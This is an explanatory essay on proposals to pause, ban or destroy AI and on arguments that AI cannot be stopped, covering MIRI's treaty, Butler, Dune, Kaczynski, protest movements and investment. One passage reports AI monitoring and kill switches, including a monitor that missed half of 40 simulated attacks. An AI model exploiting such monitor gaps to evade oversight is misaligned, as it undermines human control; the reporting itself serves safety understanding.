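# Calls to stop or destroy AI by revolt, and the arguments that it cannot be switched off

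## What switching AI off would mean

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) want to stop the technology, not just regulate it, and a few want to destroy the machines that already exist. Their reasons include lost jobs, concentrated corporate power and the fear that AI far more capable than people would wipe humanity out. The most radical borrow a slogan from Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humans destroy all thinking machines in an uprising called the Butlerian Jihad. The usual reply is the inevitability claim, which holds that it is too late and AI development will continue whatever anyone does.

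The dispute is mostly about large models, programs whose behavior comes from numbers called model weights. A computer adjusts the weights automatically during training, and anyone who has them can copy the trained model as a file. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing capacity of specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

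OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known American developers. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in an Indian daily, counted 44 major models from these four between January and 18 November 2026, twelve of them in the last six weeks. The firms that make chips, rent out computing and build models increasingly overlap, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to Google and Microsoft, which also design their own, and Apple builds on Google's models. Amazon has released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the platform where developers share such models. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI postponed its own listing, and its chief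 executive, Sam Altman, cited safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

### Four aims

The mildest demand is a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The letter also asked Congress for the legal and technical means to impose such a pause, and for a register of large computing facilities.

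In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out what such a ban could look like as a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI argues that superintelligence built with current methods would probably end in human extinction. The draft treaty measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. It would forbid new runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup>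 and 10<sup>24</sup>. This ceiling is low, since by their estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. People could still use existing models of that size, because the draft aims to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe.

The line between a pause and a ban is blurry in practice. The MIRI draft sets conditions for lifting its restrictions, such as a years-long record of success in making AI systems do what their designers intend, but its authors think meeting them could take decades. Both a pause and a ban are halts, meaning that the development of more capable AI stops while existing systems keep running. Some writers use "halt" more broadly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper, uses it to cover the deployment of frontier systems as well as their development.

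Another aim is reversal, which means removing systems already in use. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a modest version to senators in July 2023, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*. Under his plan for involuntary recalls, a company whose system broke the rules would have to withdraw it until the company could demonstrate that the violation would never recur. Russell wanted to give companies a reason to understand their products, not to abolish them. A late halt might also require some reversal. Scher and colleagues point out that controls on training are no longer enough once someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running.

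The last aim is to destroy all AI, which is what a literal Butlerian Jihad would mean. That would include the narrow programs that steer cars, which the MIRI draft explicitly protects, as well as chatbots. Scher and colleagues consider one step in this direction, in which governments would decommission the existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country that later broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to intervene. If the chips were still in place, it could move quickly. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips anyway, because they want people to go on using today's AI, doubt that a harsher treaty would be politically viable, and are optimistic that inspectors and determined governments could stop a country that cheated.

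### Means

None of these aims determines how people pursue it. Someone could rely only on elections to get every chip scrapped, or turn to sabotage to force a six-month pause.

A national law is the most ordinary route. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley circulated a framework under which companies would need a license for high-risk AI development, with an independent body to oversee them. Such a law binds companies within one country's reach. A treaty would cover more countries, but each party would want a way to check that the others were complying. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on such a treaty, cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases as evidence that states have done similar things "to some extent", but warns against thinking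 that this treaty would be normal.

Peaceful protest works indirectly, by influencing the legislators, companies or diplomats who can switch AI off. Sabotage bypasses them. Its oldest form is machine-breaking, the deliberate destruction of machines by people who object to them or to how others use them. Revolution goes further and attacks the political order that protects the industry. Revolutionary action means mass revolt, sabotage or other force outside the law, intended to end AI rather than regulate it.

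Legal means of stopping AI can also be forcible. Under the MIRI draft, states would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a violator and could escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. Governments would exercise this coercion under agreed rules. A halt also has to last, so someone has to monitor it throughout. A revolt that destroyed a great deal of hardware but left no authority able to prevent rebuilding would only bring about a pause of unknown length.

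### What there is to remove

"AI" is shorthand for several quite different things, and removing one of them leaves the others where they were.

| Component | What it is | What removal would take |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Specialized processors that supply compute | Governments find the existing stock, scrap it or lock it away, and stop new production |
| Data centers | Buildings that house, power and cool the chips | Owners or the state close them or turn them over to other computing |
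| Electricity | The general power supply | Suppliers refuse AI customers while still serving everyone else |
| Model weights | The trained model, stored as a file | Every holder deletes every copy, including private downloads |
| Published methods | Papers, textbooks and program code | Nobody can recall what is already in print; a state can restrict new research |
| Trained people | Researchers and engineers who can build models | They give up the work and train no successors |

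The first three are physical and bulky. This is largely why Scher and colleagues think verification is practical. AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Their draft would require any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also apply to organizations much smaller than the big companies.

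The last three are forms of knowledge. Written methods leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and personal contact. If enough of that skill decayed, along with the tools and institutions around it, a society would lose the ability to make something it once knew how to make, which is called un-invention. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

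They want to restrict research because hardware and knowledge can substitute for each other. According to the estimate they use, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year as methods improve. Five more years at that rate would cut it by a factor of roughly 240. A regime that watched only large data centers would then miss smaller computers that had become just as dangerous, and they concede that these might eventually include consumer machines. So even a halt, which leaves every existing chip and model alone, has to restrict research, while a reversal has to deal with everything in the table.

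### One system or a whole industry

Stopping one misbehaving AI system is a much smaller job, and companies are already working on it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes several attempts. Under OpenAI's redesigned response process, an AI monitor reads the reasoning of the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Salesforce's MuleSoft unit sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs to act.

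Monitoring is still unfinished work. Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. It missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Axios notes that a powerful system also has "no single plug to pull", because it runs across many computers.

Even if all of these brakes worked perfectly, the company would still have its weights, chips and staff, and could start the system again the next morning. Its competitors would not have stopped. Ending an industry means everyone able to build such systems stops and nobody starts again. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research agenda uses "off switch" for something on this scale, humanity's ability to monitor and restrict AI development. MIRI would build that ability first and then probably use it for a long-term halt. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think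 tank, falls between stopping one system and ending the industry. It describes chips that run only with a valid license, which could cut off one rogue system or a great many, provided that the countries with access to advanced chips coordinate to put the mechanism into all those chips.

### The inevitability claim

The claim that nobody can stop AI is really three arguments, and people slide between them.

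One argument is that companies have put so much into capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips), and expect so much back, that nobody in a position to stop will choose to. Russell made a version of this argument to senators when he estimated the cash value of human-level AI at no less than $14 quadrillion and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Another argument is that nobody can un-invent AI, because the methods are public and the weights can be copied like any other file. A third is that whoever stops will fall behind someone who doesn't. Scher and colleagues, who favor a halt, accept much of this argument. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up.

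Each of these arguments can fail without the others failing, and they apply to different aims. The knowledge argument is strongest against destroying all AI permanently and weaker against a halt, because a halt doesn't require anyone to forget anything. Rivalry is a strong argument against a halt in one country, but Scher and colleagues see it as the reason to want a treaty. The money argument is about whether people are willing to stop, so it matters most when a plan needs the consent of those who profit.

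Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, shows lawmakers using the claim. The study covers about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and found three recurring shared understandings: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the national interest. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism", and it includes most of the rivalry argument.

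The study gives representative examples rather than a tally, so it shows that witnesses and senators made the claim but not how often. Its headcount is also inconsistent. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, at ten of sixteen, but says elsewhere that 21 people testified. The appendix also lists 21, which would put the industry's share at a little under half.

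The clearest industry example comes from William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia. He told the subcommittee in September 2023 that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are published and software crosses borders at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Leach reads such statements as an argument that laws to limit the spread of AI are neither possible nor desirable, but the full text of Dally's statement supports only part of that. Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally*, adds that no nation or company controls a "chokepoint" to AI development. He concludes from both points that rules will not work unless every major power takes part. He also backed licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors. Dally, whose employer sells chips around the world, is arguing against one country acting alone, which is compatible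 with a treaty. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not share his premise, and had told the same subcommittee in July that hardware has substantially more bottlenecks than software does.

Dally also assured the senators that humans will always decide how much power to hand over to AI models. This doesn't contradict the genie remark, which is about the technology as a whole, because the assurance is about controlling a particular system.

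Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, made the argument about money. In July 2023 he said that some experts wanted a pause, but "I don't think it's going to happen", because AI was in a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach treats this as the logic of inevitability ruling out legislation that would slow or meaningfully shape AI. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025) records that seven weeks later he opened the next hearing by presenting his licensing framework and declaring that "there will be regulation", with only the timing and content in doubt. So he doubted that a pause would happen, but not that Congress could make law for AI. The conditions he described are a good reason to expect no pause as long as nobody legislates, but they don't show that legislation is impossible.

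## The case for a revolt against the machines

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent *Darwin Among the Machines*, an early call to destroy every machine, to a Christchurch newspaper under the name "Cellarius". It includes a reply to people who say it is too late to destroy them. Butler borrows his method from Charles Darwin, whose *On the Origin of Species* had been published less than four years earlier.

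Butler argues that machines descend from one another much as animals do, starting with the lever, and that they have changed far faster than any animal or plant. People take the place of natural selection because they select the machines that serve them best. They also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thinks will do for machines what intellect did for humans. He concludes that people are building their own successors and will become to machines what horses and dogs are now to people.

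He doesn't expect anyone to suffer. The machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, so they would treat people kindly, and he thinks humans would probably be better off tame than wild. He objects to humans losing control of the world. Every day, he says, more people spend their lives tending machines, and the outcome is "simply a question of time". He concludes that humanity should declare war at once, destroy every machine without exception and return to its primeval condition.

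Butler then considers the objection that this can't be done. He says the objection "at once proves that the mischief is already done", because it means people have raised a race of beings they cannot destroy and have accepted their own bondage. On this view, anyone who tries to calm critics by saying the machines can't be stopped has conceded the critics' point.

The argument does not show that machines rule people, only that people need them. People might be unable to destroy all machines simply because they would starve without them. Butler himself says the need is mutual, and that machines would fare as badly or worse if humans died out. People who can't give up every machine might still be able to give up one kind. For example, a country that could not live without electricity might manage without frontier models.

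It's hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. He ends the letter by presenting the subject "gratis" to the local Philosophical Society, and two years later he published another article that treated machines as extra human limbs. But he kept working on the idea, and in a preface to his novel *Erewhon* he recalls that he wrote the letter before the rest of the book.

The novel, published in 1872, is about a traveler who finds a country that got rid of its advanced machines centuries ago, after a professor's treatise persuaded it to. The professor admits that existing machines are harmless, but he fears how fast machines are changing and wants to destroy the most advanced ones while people still can. He would destroy only as many as people can spare. He thinks people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and scrap of clothing at once, and that even the sudden loss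 of steam power would bring anarchy, because the population has grown to depend on it.

The country then argues for years over how far back to go. It settles on scrapping everything invented in the previous 271 years, a limit just long enough to include a mangle popular with washerwomen, and bans further invention. So Butler's second version combines a halt with a partial reversal. He doesn't present it as peaceful, since the narrator also hears of a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" that halved the population.

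### What Herbert's revolt was against

The name of the Butlerian Jihad in Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is a nod to *Erewhon*, according to Plough's *Maniacal Visions*. Herbert says little about the event, which took place some ten thousand years before the story begins. His glossary describes a crusade against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots that lasted 93 years and left behind the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

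Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* attributes the revolt in *Dune* to humans relying on machines so heavily that a class of technocrats came to rule them. The rebels feared these people more than the machines. A character in the novel explains that men handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of freedom, which "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them." The image of robots hunting humans comes mostly from the prequels that Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson wrote after Herbert's death.

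The same character also approves of the revolt because it took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop. Herbert returned to this idea in *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), where the emperor Leto says that the Jihad was aimed at "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". If the problem is who controls the machines, people could take control away from those owners, but a change of owner won't help if the problem is what reliance on machines does to human judgment.

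None of this is evidence that such a revolt could succeed. Benjamín Labatut opens his Harper's essay *The Gods of Logic* (2024) by wondering whether millions or perhaps trillions died in the Jihad, then reminds readers that it never happened. Herbert also had a practical reason to invent it, because a distant future without computers let him write about power and human abilities instead.

### Kaczynski and the collapse of the whole system

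Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 for a cause like this one. He mailed or planted 16 bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995. Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store in Sacramento, died in 1985. Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, died at home in New Jersey in 1994. Gilbert Murray, who headed a forestry trade association, died in 1995 when he opened a package addressed to his predecessor. Two bombs in 1993 maimed the computer scientist David Gelernter and the geneticist Charles Epstein.

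Kaczynski offered to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and the *Washington Post* did so in September 1995. His brother recognized the ideas and went to the authorities. The FBI arrested Kaczynski the following April. He pleaded guilty in 1998, received a life sentence and died in prison in 2023.

Kaczynski begins the essay by arguing that people have a psychological need to pursue goals that take real effort, to reach at least some of them, and to do so under their own direction. He thinks industrial society frustrates this need because staying alive now takes mostly obedience, and people fill the rest of their time with substitutes such as careers and hobbies.

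He then argues that nobody can repair this. A complex technical system has to regulate what people do or it won't function, so people lose freedom whoever governs it. They also can't keep the good parts and drop the bad ones, since modern medicine, for example, needs advanced chemistry, computing and a rich economy to pay for it. And people give up some freedom with each new technology because each advance looks attractive on its own. His example is the car, which nobody had to own at first, but as cities spread out around it, most people could no longer get to work without one.

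He argues that small reforms therefore won't last, while one big enough to last would transform society in ways nobody could predict, and few people would dare to try it. He concludes that revolution is easier than reform and has to bring down the entire technological system. He doesn't seek to overthrow governments as an end in itself, and he says the revolution may or may not involve physical violence. But he admits that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world can't feed its population without advanced technology.

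The essay treats AI as the last stage of this process. Kaczynski expects people to leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines make better ones, until "turning them off would amount to suicide". Butler's reply to the objector is similar, but Butler's professor took dependence as a reason to spare some machines, while Kaczynski takes it as a reason to revolt soon. His argument also implies that a revolt against AI alone would not be enough, since a society that kept the rest of its technology would be on course to build AI again.

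Kaczynski set conditions for success, some in the essay and others in a later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). The revolution has to be worldwide. It needs a single, concrete objective whose results are irreversible, so that society stays transformed without further effort. A small, committed minority has to carry it out and keep out recruits with other goals. They have to finish before the movement's founders die or lose their influence, because he thinks every radical movement that gains great power becomes corrupt.

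The collapse would have to be worldwide, which is already very hard to achieve. Kaczynski concedes that the system might not fall everywhere at about the same time, and that an attempt could leave dictators in control of it. He calls this a risk that people have to take, but his later theory makes the danger look greater. In the 2016 book he argues that competition favors organizations that grab power with little thought for the distant future. An industrial state that survived while its rivals collapsed would have an enormous advantage over them, so a partial success would probably leave the world under the control of the kind of organization he most feared.

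Even by his own account, he doesn't meet the irreversibility condition. He argues that technology that depends on large organizations regresses when those organizations break down, and cites the fall of Rome. But when he asks whether industry would eventually return, he answers "maybe", and adds that there is no use worrying about events 500 or 1,000 years away. He is therefore offering a very long pause, and even that assumes that survivors who remember antibiotics, and have books and scrap metal, don't try to rebuild much sooner.

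His conditions for the movement itself conflict with the condition that it be worldwide. A group small and strict enough to stay pure would struggle to act on every continent, and one large enough to do so would attract the recruits he wants to exclude. His conditions are also in tension with his claim that nobody can rationally steer a society's development. Wrecking something takes less foresight than steering it, as a defender could point out, but his conditions are about what happens for centuries afterwards.

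His claim that reform must fail is a separate one, and it is so broad that even one lasting restriction on a valuable technology would count against it. If the claim is wrong, he loses his reason for preferring collapse to a law.

### Violent opponents of technology since then

In *Stop the Machines* (2025), Mauro Lubrano, a researcher on terrorism at the University of Bath, divides the violent opponents of technology into three milieus. Insurrectionary anarchists see technology as a tool that states and companies use to dominate people, and want to free people from it. Eco-extremists defend wild nature, often against humanity as a whole. Eco-fascists think that modern technology corrupts a race and the land it belongs to, and want an ethnically pure society.

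Kaczynski influenced some eco-extremists, anarchists and eco-fascists, but he did not produce a movement that follows his program. Individualists Tending to the Wild, an eco-extremist group whose bomb injured two academics in Mexico in 2011, came to reject revolution. Its members attack technology without expecting to bring it down. Anarchists and eco-fascists would each find the other's victory intolerable.

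Lubrano's categories are therefore a poor guide to what a mass revolt against AI would look like. They describe small groups that share an enemy but disagree about what should replace it. Kaczynski's movement would have to turn most of them away under his own rule against recruits with other goals.

### Jihad by legislation

Many writers who use Herbert's slogan do not want a revolt. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel published "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI" on 30 June 2021, and its subtitle proposed banning AI research "by treating it like human-animal hybrids". He meant only research towards strong AI, a general intelligence like a person's, and would allow weak AI, which does particular tasks.

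Hoel made a moral argument against advanced AI. Most arguments against it start from the chance that it will kill everyone, which he thought was a weak basis because people can calculate expected benefits as easily as expected harms. He argued that building a mind by trial and error would probably produce monstrous failures. If it succeeded, he asked, what could anyone do with such minds "besides effectively have robotic slaves"? He concluded that strong AI would be an abomination even if it turned out to be safe.

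Hoel's proposed remedy was for companies to show that a planned AI was specialized, couldn't pass certain general tests and was not conscious in the way humans are. In *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*, the science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries replied that nobody knows how to test for consciousness, and that a company could only find out whether its AI passes the tests by building it. If the AI did pass, he asked, should the company euthanize it? This is a serious problem for Hoel's consciousness test, but less of one for a limit on training compute, which a regulator can apply before a company builds the AI.

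Hoel's plan for enforcement was quite conventional. In the comments under the essay on his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he told a reader that weak AI was unstoppable but strong AI might not be, because only the biggest technology companies would have the compute and expertise to train it. That made regulation possible, and he told another reader that "good old public/government regulation" would work. Despite its title, Compact's *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I* is similarly conventional and appeals to statesmen to put people's livelihoods first.

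### Sabotage and refusal

Ali Alkhatib (2024), a former director of the Center for Applied Data Ethics, writes in *Destroy AI* that he has lost interest in making algorithmic systems fairer, more transparent or more accountable, and wants to make "the moral case for sabotaging, circumventing, and destroying" them. He bases his argument on the failure of his own field, human-computer interaction, which studies how to design technology around people. Its researchers have tried to make systems that separate families, choose bombing targets or deny medical care less harmful. In his view, such systems exist to facilitate violence, so they cannot be run more kindly.

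He then reverses the burden of proof, arguing that people should be ready to destroy any system that "fail[s] to make a compelling affirmative case" for its existence, and that the threat has to be credible. He invokes the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He targets systems and the political projects around them, and doesn't call for attacks on people.

This program is much narrower than Kaczynski's, since a system shown to be worth keeping could stay. But Alkhatib doesn't say who would decide, or what would happen when people disagreed, as a cancer patient and an illustrator might about the same model. He also moves quickly from claiming that reform has failed to claiming that it can't succeed, and admits he sees no good reason "to unpack a whole case for it". Among the projects he praises is Glaze, a University of Chicago tool that alters digital images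 so that AI models can't easily copy an artist's style. Artists can legally use it on their own work, so it is closer to refusal than to sabotage.

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, makes the fuller case for refusal in *Resisting AI* (2022). He argues that AI sorts people by statistical correlation and that institutions treat the result as grounds for action, often while cutting services. This lets them withhold rights without legal process, which he calls an algorithmic state of exception. An essay in *Logic* uses the no-fly list as a prototype of this. People on the list can't board a plane and can't challenge the reasons. According to a leaked American guide, officials didn't need "irrefutable evidence or concrete facts" to add a name.

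McQuillan subtitles the book "An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence" because he fears that far-right governments would find this machinery ready for use. He wants workers and communities to form councils that could refuse a system, and to build mutual aid in place of the services it rations. The program is radical because it would change institutions as well as software, but it relies on people withdrawing their cooperation. Butler's letter helps explain why that might work, since people can stop tending the machines for as long as the machines need them.

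### The people's off switch

The calls of 2026 draw on a popular movement directed mostly at data centers. Kelley, in *Globalize the Resistance to AI*, counts nearly 200 American localities with data center moratoriums, and New York became the first state to pause construction, for one year. Kelley thinks these victories have done little to slow AI, because the companies can build elsewhere. Google, for instance, has started building a $15 billion data center in Andhra Pradesh, India.

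Kelley therefore wants American protesters to link up with those in India and elsewhere and demand a moratorium on AI development itself. He calls this a "people's off switch", borrowing the image of a switch from Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The means he describes, though the phrase may suggest sabotage, are protest and legislation.

The polls Kelley relies on give his case less support than it needs. He cites a Gallup finding that 71 percent of Americans oppose AI data centers in their own communities. But in an NBC survey reported in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, only 46 percent had a negative view of AI itself, and 26 percent had a positive one. People who keep a data center out of their town may be satisfied with that and stop there. Kelley knows this and complains about "not in my backyard" politics. Workers Vanguard's *Labor Must Lead Fight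 Against AI Bosses* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that people fight data centers because it is one of the few ways they can act against AI at all.

Other left-wing writers ask for less than a general halt. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) calls for a moratorium on new facilities and computing capacity for training the largest frontier models until enforceable standards exist, but says "we need not abandon AI entirely". Nichols's *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance* (*The Nation*, 2026) adopts the Luddites' name and ties it to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centers. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

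In the socialist *Anti-AI Manifesto*, Levi (2026) accepts force as a means to end capitalism, after which AI would help to abolish labor. Levi asks readers to join a socialist party, organize workers and "recognize the necessity of violence to establish democracy" and to fight imperialist reaction, and dismisses both blanket rejection of the technology and individual boycotts. Chapman (2026), in *AI Socialism*, reads the manifesto as an attack on ownership, and reports that Levi published a self-critique in September and has since proposed a working group within the Democratic Socialists of America. Because Levi doesn't want to end AI, this isn't revolutionary action against AI under a strict definition.

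### PauseAI and Stop AI

Groups that campaign against AI mainly because it might kill everyone have had to decide which tactics they will accept, and the attack on Sam Altman's home has made that decision more pressing. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. It rejects violence and keeps its protests legal.

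Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest, which they describe as nonviolent civil disobedience. Blocking a doorway is illegal, but it damages nothing and is meant to win over a jury and the public. Stop AI says it rules out using force against the industry.

In November 2025, Stop AI, which is committed to nonviolence, reported that one of its founders had assaulted another member and made statements renouncing nonviolence. The group expelled him and alerted the police, and OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. The episode suggests that a group's commitment to nonviolence doesn't bind everyone who shares its fears, particularly when they fear human extinction. But Stop AI's action against one of its own founders is hard to reconcile with the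 idea that its nonviolence is a pretense.

Larger demonstrations have been peaceful. A reporter for Understanding AI attended "Stop the AI Race" in San Francisco on 21 March 2026 and describes it as the largest AI safety protest in American history. Soares and David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor, spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters. Most of the people the reporter spoke to were worried about AI taking over the world.

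### A religious case against a Jihad

James Poulos, an editor at Blaze Media, dislikes much of what the technology companies are doing but rejects Herbert's revolt as a model. His reasons, given in The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, are largely Christian. He thinks people turn to holy war because they have lost faith that God will deal with evil, and that a story set in a universe without Christ has no spiritual authority to guide them.

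Poulos's argument from history doesn't depend on sharing his religion. For about 500 years, he writes, Westerners have fought wars they saw as so existential that the end made any means sacred, killing millions and inventing ever more powerful weapons. He therefore expects a war against technology to repeat the cycle. This is plausible for AI in particular, since both sides would have strong reasons to use it. His evidence from *Dune* is weaker because it is fiction, and the detail he gives most weight to, that humanity had to irradiate the Earth to beat the machines, comes from the later prequels.

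Poulos also groups quite different proposals together, counting "calling in the airstrikes on the data centers" as a jihad-like option. That idea became notorious in 2023, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce an international agreement. Even if one finds this reckless, it is treaty enforcement rather than a revolt.

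He instead recommends that people freely press the "off" button and concentrate on being human. This is hard to fault as personal advice, but giving up chatbots doesn't stop a company from training the next model. People who fear extinction or losing their jobs will want to know who will stop the company.

### Who owns the machines

Socialists have long answered machine-breakers by arguing that workers should go after the owner and keep the machine. Herbert's line about "other men with machines" fits this argument well. Sanders has proposed transferring 50 percent of the largest AI firms' stock to a public fund. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) goes further, arguing that elites could keep control of a publicly owned company and that the workers whose jobs are at risk may be the largest stakeholders in the technology's future.

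*The silent bomb*, in the Australian socialist journal *Links*, applies the argument to safety. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies backed a slower pace of development but signaled that none could slow down alone, because competitors would overtake it. The article argues that since they understand the risks, the core of the problem must lie in "the structure of ownership and competition".

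The sharpest objection comes from other socialists. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is not a neutral tool that only needs a better owner. Workers can bargain over pay because they know things that employers need. Investors put billions into AI to get that knowledge more cheaply, which weakens workers' ability to bargain. A public fund holding half the shares would profit from the same process, so the article calls for a socialist movement against AI. The argument is strong as long as people live by selling their skills, but it would be much weaker in the society Levi hopes for, which would share income in another way.

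AI also harms workers who help make it, as well as those who compete with it. Waging Nonviolence (2026) describes people, largely in Kenya, who earned $2 an hour sorting through repulsive text so that ChatGPT could learn not to repeat it. The ownership reply is strongest against this kind of grievance, because a different owner could pay these workers properly and give them better conditions.

Public ownership addresses the other complaints less well. If only one country adopted it, that country would still compete with the rest, so the pressure that Links describes would move from companies to states. If MIRI is right about the danger of superintelligence, it would be dangerous whoever owned it. Butler and Kaczynski feared that people would come to depend on machines too much to give them up, and that fear applies to a well-run public service at least as much as to a greedy monopoly.

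In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips takes up both problems and criticizes people on the left who dismiss warnings about AI as advertising for the industry. Phillips looks for a way to combine union power with state regulation in a "pincer movement" against the dangers. The program is meant to control AI, and possibly stop some of it, and it relies on institutions that Kaczynski wanted to bring down.

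## The claim that investment makes AI unstoppable

People who want to stop AI, by revolt or by law, are often told that too much money is at stake for that to happen. Five factors could make this true: expected profit, competition between companies, money already spent, lobbying, and an economy that depends on the spending.

Companies expect to profit because customers want more computing than they can buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*, reports that in May the credit rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by six American firms (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and Alphabet, Google's parent). Moody's expected them to spend $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Other estimates for 2026 range from more than $690 billion in The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US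 data center projects* (2026) to more than $800 billion in Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The estimates probably differ because they cover different companies and date from different months.

Revenue is also growing fast. Microsoft's AI revenue passed $37 billion, up 123 percent in a year, according to Lichtenberg. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). The three largest cloud companies added about $700 billion in contracts for future business in two quarters.

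Competition discourages restraint, because a company that holds back may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

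The cloud companies with good credit ratings have borrowed around $240 billion since September 2025. The three largest have also signed $379 billion in leases that have not yet begun, on the assumption that builders will finish particular sites on schedule.

The industry also has allies in government. American Journal News, a partisan outlet, says in *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) that Republican campaign groups took donations from Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. ProPublica reports in *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* that hundreds of President Trump's political appointees, or their spouses, had financial ties to AI companies and data center developers.

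Finally, a government might be afraid to stop the spending. Data center construction is driving much of American economic growth, according to the Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, so a slowdown could hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. If all five mechanisms work, they reinforce one another. Profits pay for lobbying, lobbying protects the construction, and the construction draws in more savings and gives more voters a reason to protect it.

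### What the companies stopped in 2026

Companies have a profit motive to build only as long as they expect a profit. The revenue figures for Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI total about $170 billion, some of it probably counted twice because AI developers pay cloud companies for computing. Capital expenditure is more than four times as much. The comparison is rough, because a data center earns money for years and also serves customers who don't use AI. But investors are clearly paying for revenue that hasn't arrived yet, and a new law or higher interest rates could change what they expect.

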